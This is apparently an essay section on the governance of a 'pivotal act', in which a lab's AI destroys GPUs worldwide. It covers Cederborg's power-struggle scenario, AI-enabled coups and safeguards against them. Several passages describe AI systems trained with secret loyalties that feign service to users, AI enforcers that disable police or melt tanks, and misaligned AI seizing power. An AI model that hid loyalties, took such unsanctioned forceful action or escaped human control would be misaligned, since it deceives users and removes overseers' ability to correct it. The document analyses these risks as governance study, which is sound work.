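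Governments might not know who was responsible, either. In an exercise for RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was behind the attack, because the answer would shape the international response. If computers suddenly failed in data centres all over the world, a government might suspect a rogue AI, a foreign enemy or a laboratory trying to save humanity. A laboratory that was responsible could say so, but it would have to convince nuclear powers that it was telling the truth and that the attack was over.

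### A delay, or a world government

Burning all GPUs, Yudkowsky's example of a decisive act, would not be enough by itself, because factories could make more. One engineer estimated that it takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into finished chips, so if the factories survived, new chips could start arriving within six months. Destroying the factories too would delay new chips by years, but people would still know how to rebuild the factories.

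The delay will last only if somebody prevents the rebuilding. One commenter suggested machines that stay in the environment and destroy any GPU they find. Another replied that people would invent chips that fell outside the machines' definition of a GPU. The machines, or whoever controlled them, would then need to revise the definition and decide whether to exempt a hospital or a weather service. The second commenter concluded that any truly decisive act would practically turn the AI team into a world government.

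The task would also grow over time. Bensinger, discussing Nate Soares's essay *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, predicted that as computers and algorithms improve, people will eventually be able to train a world-destroying AI on an ordinary personal computer. An enforcer that starts by monitoring a few dozen data centres might end up having to monitor every household.

Another participant thought governments could build up controls in the order the danger spreads. The largest states would first make an agreement, then stop the technology from reaching other states, and finally regulate companies and individuals. Arms control had sometimes moved quickly. Britain proposed a biological weapons treaty in August 1968 and countries signed it in 1972, while the United States and Russia took about two years to agree on New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. Bensinger doubted there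 would be decades for consensus to develop. He thought AI might go from matching the best human scientists to far surpassing them in a year, or perhaps five.

Enforcement by treaty would be intrusive too, but countries would have agreed to it and could complain, renegotiate or leave. Enforcement by a project's AI also depends on that AI staying obedient for as long as the ban lasts. A 1 per cent chance each year that it stopped obeying would amount to a chance of about 26 per cent over 30 years.

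### Who would control the project the next morning?

A private team would immediately have to deal with its own government. Yudkowsky had no realistic plan for this, but he pointed out that if an AI could safely find and melt every GPU on Earth, getting it to melt other things, or to show convincingly that it could, probably wouldn't be much harder. A government might hesitate to send police to the laboratory if it believed the AI could destroy its tanks.

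This might protect the team from arrest, but only by placing it above the law. A team that meant to disable some chips and then stop would have to keep threatening its own government, perhaps for years. If the team gave in, the government would have an obedient superintelligence and no competitors, and could use that power for any purpose it liked. Yudkowsky counted this as part of the difficulty, since a successful act has to include whatever prevents things from "falling over immediately afterwards".

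Government backing from the start would avoid a fight with the police, but officials would then decide how to use the AI.

### Time pressure from inside the group

Even if nobody takes the AI away, its owners may have less time than they expect. A pivotal act is supposed to let people decide about the future without hurry, but Thomas Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* that a power struggle among the people in charge could make them hurry.

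His scenario resembles Arbital's plan to upload fifty researchers, with everything possible going right. It goes like this:

1. A group of people keep making themselves more intelligent. As a precaution, they try each new version of their method on only a quarter of the group.
2. They build a limited AI that uploads them, permanently removes the threat from every other AI project, and keeps them all calm and sane. They now have unlimited time to think.
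3. The limited AI lets the group launch a second, far more powerful AI that will act on its own to shape the world. This takes a majority vote, and a majority can also take away a member's vote. The limited AI guarantees that the new AI will pursue exactly the aim they choose.
4. There is already a popular proposal for this aim. Nobody has found a serious flaw in it, but the group had planned to study it for a long time.
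5. The newest and most intelligent members realise that their upgrade has changed their values. If the others notice, they may take away these members' votes.
6. The newest members therefore want to launch soon, while they can still influence the details. They persuade the others that waiting is dangerous, which is partly true, since the next upgrade might change people's values again.
7. The group votes to launch. The new AI faithfully pursues an aim that nobody has properly examined.

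Such an aim could have a terrible flaw. Cederborg's example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. This version, in which something like a parliament represents people's different wishes, was a prominent proposal for years before anyone noticed that it gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake. Cederborg thinks an AI that successfully carried it out would be much worse than extinction. He also argues that people who are good at making an AI pursue an aim aren't necessarily good at judging the aim, just as engineers who can put a man on the Moon may not be able to predict how that will affect society.

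The generous assumptions about safety strengthen the argument, because the problem remains even if the AI is perfectly obedient and all rivals are gone. The result holds only if the group can take an irreversible step, some members expect to lose power if they wait, those members can win the vote, and more time would have revealed the flaw.

Winning the vote is the most doubtful of these. If only a quarter of the group has changed, the newest members need more than a quarter of the total votes from people who don't share their new values. Cederborg thinks the most capable minds in the group might well manage this. But the others are calm and rational by assumption, and they might wonder why the newest members have suddenly lost interest in a study that everyone agreed to.

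But his conclusion doesn't depend on secrets or changed values. He also imagines ordinary people controlling the limited AI through a referendum that needs a two-thirds majority. If 70 per cent favour one proposal and their share falls by a percentage point every year, they will lose the power to launch it within four years. So they might take a risk that they wouldn't take if their majority were secure.

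A fixed waiting period could help. The limited AI might refuse to launch anything for the first thousand years of the researchers' time, or about five weeks in the outside world at the speed of Arbital's uploads. Nobody would gain by rushing a vote during that period. But the group would have to adopt the rule before it split into factions, and make it impossible for a later majority to repeal.

### When a leader no longer needs other people

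In Cederborg's scenario, the group votes. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a few people, or even one, could instead use advanced AI to seize power. Coup leaders have usually needed soldiers, officials and engineers, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse to help. AI that can do their work may remove this check, because a leader can design it to obey.

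Secret loyalties are another danger. The head of an AI company might have a system trained to appear to serve its users while serving one person. If that system helped to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on, until governments and armies were using AI that would turn against them when told to. In a staged take-off, inspectors would have to look for a fault that somebody in charge had put there on purpose.

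Exclusive access to the best AI systems could also give a small group an overwhelming advantage in planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. A staged project creates this exclusive access by design, since it keeps its best systems to itself while it inspects them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose several safeguards. Many would also make a pivotal act harder.

| Safeguard | Likely effect on a pivotal act |
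|---|---|
| AI refuses to help anyone seize power illegally | Prevents many acts by a private team, but not necessarily one that a government has lawfully ordered |
| Independent experts check AI for secret loyalties | Little direct effect, though the experts might discover a secret plan |
| Security measures apply to senior executives too | Makes it harder for one executive to act alone, and harder for outsiders to steal the AI |
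| Developers share information about what their AI can do and how they use their computers | Warns governments and perhaps rivals |
| Several independent groups have access to the most capable AI | Takes away much of the project's advantage |
| Governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and no one person commands enough of it to seize power | Means that even a state needs many people's cooperation |

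A developer could train its AI to make an exception for acts that save the world. But anyone planning a coup could claim that exception, and would probably believe they deserved it. The checks for secret loyalties are the easiest to combine with a pivotal act. An honest project should want them because it needs to know whom its AI really obeys.

A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that people who try to seize power with AI would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power instead, because they would have to trust it and couldn't easily have other people control it. A secret pivotal act has the same weakness, because few people would know enough about the plan to notice if the AI were less obedient than it seemed.

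Better defences create a similar conflict. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* points out that if people could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm, they would be safe from an obedient one controlled by a single company, as well as from a rogue one. They could also stop a well-meaning company from carrying out a pivotal act by force, though such a well-defended world would have much less need for a pivotal act.

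Critics of MIRI worry about permanent rule by a few people, and so do two of its own researchers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists authoritarian lock-in and war between great powers as catastrophic risks from AI, alongside loss of control and misuse.

### Soares's answer

Soares accepts that a pivotal act would put the people who carry it out in enormous moral danger. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he writes that he would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but since there isn't one, whoever can prevent a catastrophe will have to do so. He thinks they should end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to a process that leaves room for moral progress. In his view, it would be as tragic for a company, a country or the whole of present-day humanity to fix its morals in place forever as it would have been for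 the ancient Romans.

He is fairly optimistic about this part, because once nobody can destroy the world tomorrow, people can take as long as they need. He also thinks a team able to solve alignment would have to be unusually competent and sane, which makes it more likely to want to give up its power. He believes the serious alignment researchers he knows of all want to avoid imposing their own values.

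These reasons are weaker than they look. Cederborg argues that solving a technical problem takes a different ability from choosing an aim, and the same is true of giving up power. The researchers who solve alignment also may not be the people who give the AI its orders, because the company's owners or the government could replace them. And Soares is describing the views of people who don't yet have this power and may think differently once they do.

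Some readers doubted that anyone could leave the future untouched. One argued that there is no neutral way to let values develop, because people's moral views agree about familiar cases but diverge in extreme ones, so whoever chooses the process also determines the outcome to some extent. Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, replied that people have a great deal in common, and that in a future with vast resources they could live in very different ways without agreeing. Another reader saw a painful conflict between keeping the future free and preventing torture, since leaving every choice open would also allow terrible ones.

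Soares is still right that a project can choose to do much less than it could. Stopping dangerous AI for 50 years would leave future people more choices than dictating how they must live. But a promise to do only that would be hard to enforce. Courts can't compel a project that could disable the police, and the AI may be able to replace staff who object. Other countries could hold the project to its promise only if they kept enough power to resist it, and that power might also let them prevent the decisive act.

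The best chance is probably to build the limits into the AI before the project uses it. Its makers could design a system that can shut down large training runs and do little else, and that needs approval from several governments before it acts. Outsiders could examine it and keep some of the keys. That would rule out a secret act, and the governments would have to agree in advance about what the AI was for. Keeping the system this narrow would also be difficult if it had to enforce the ban for decades against people trying to get around it.
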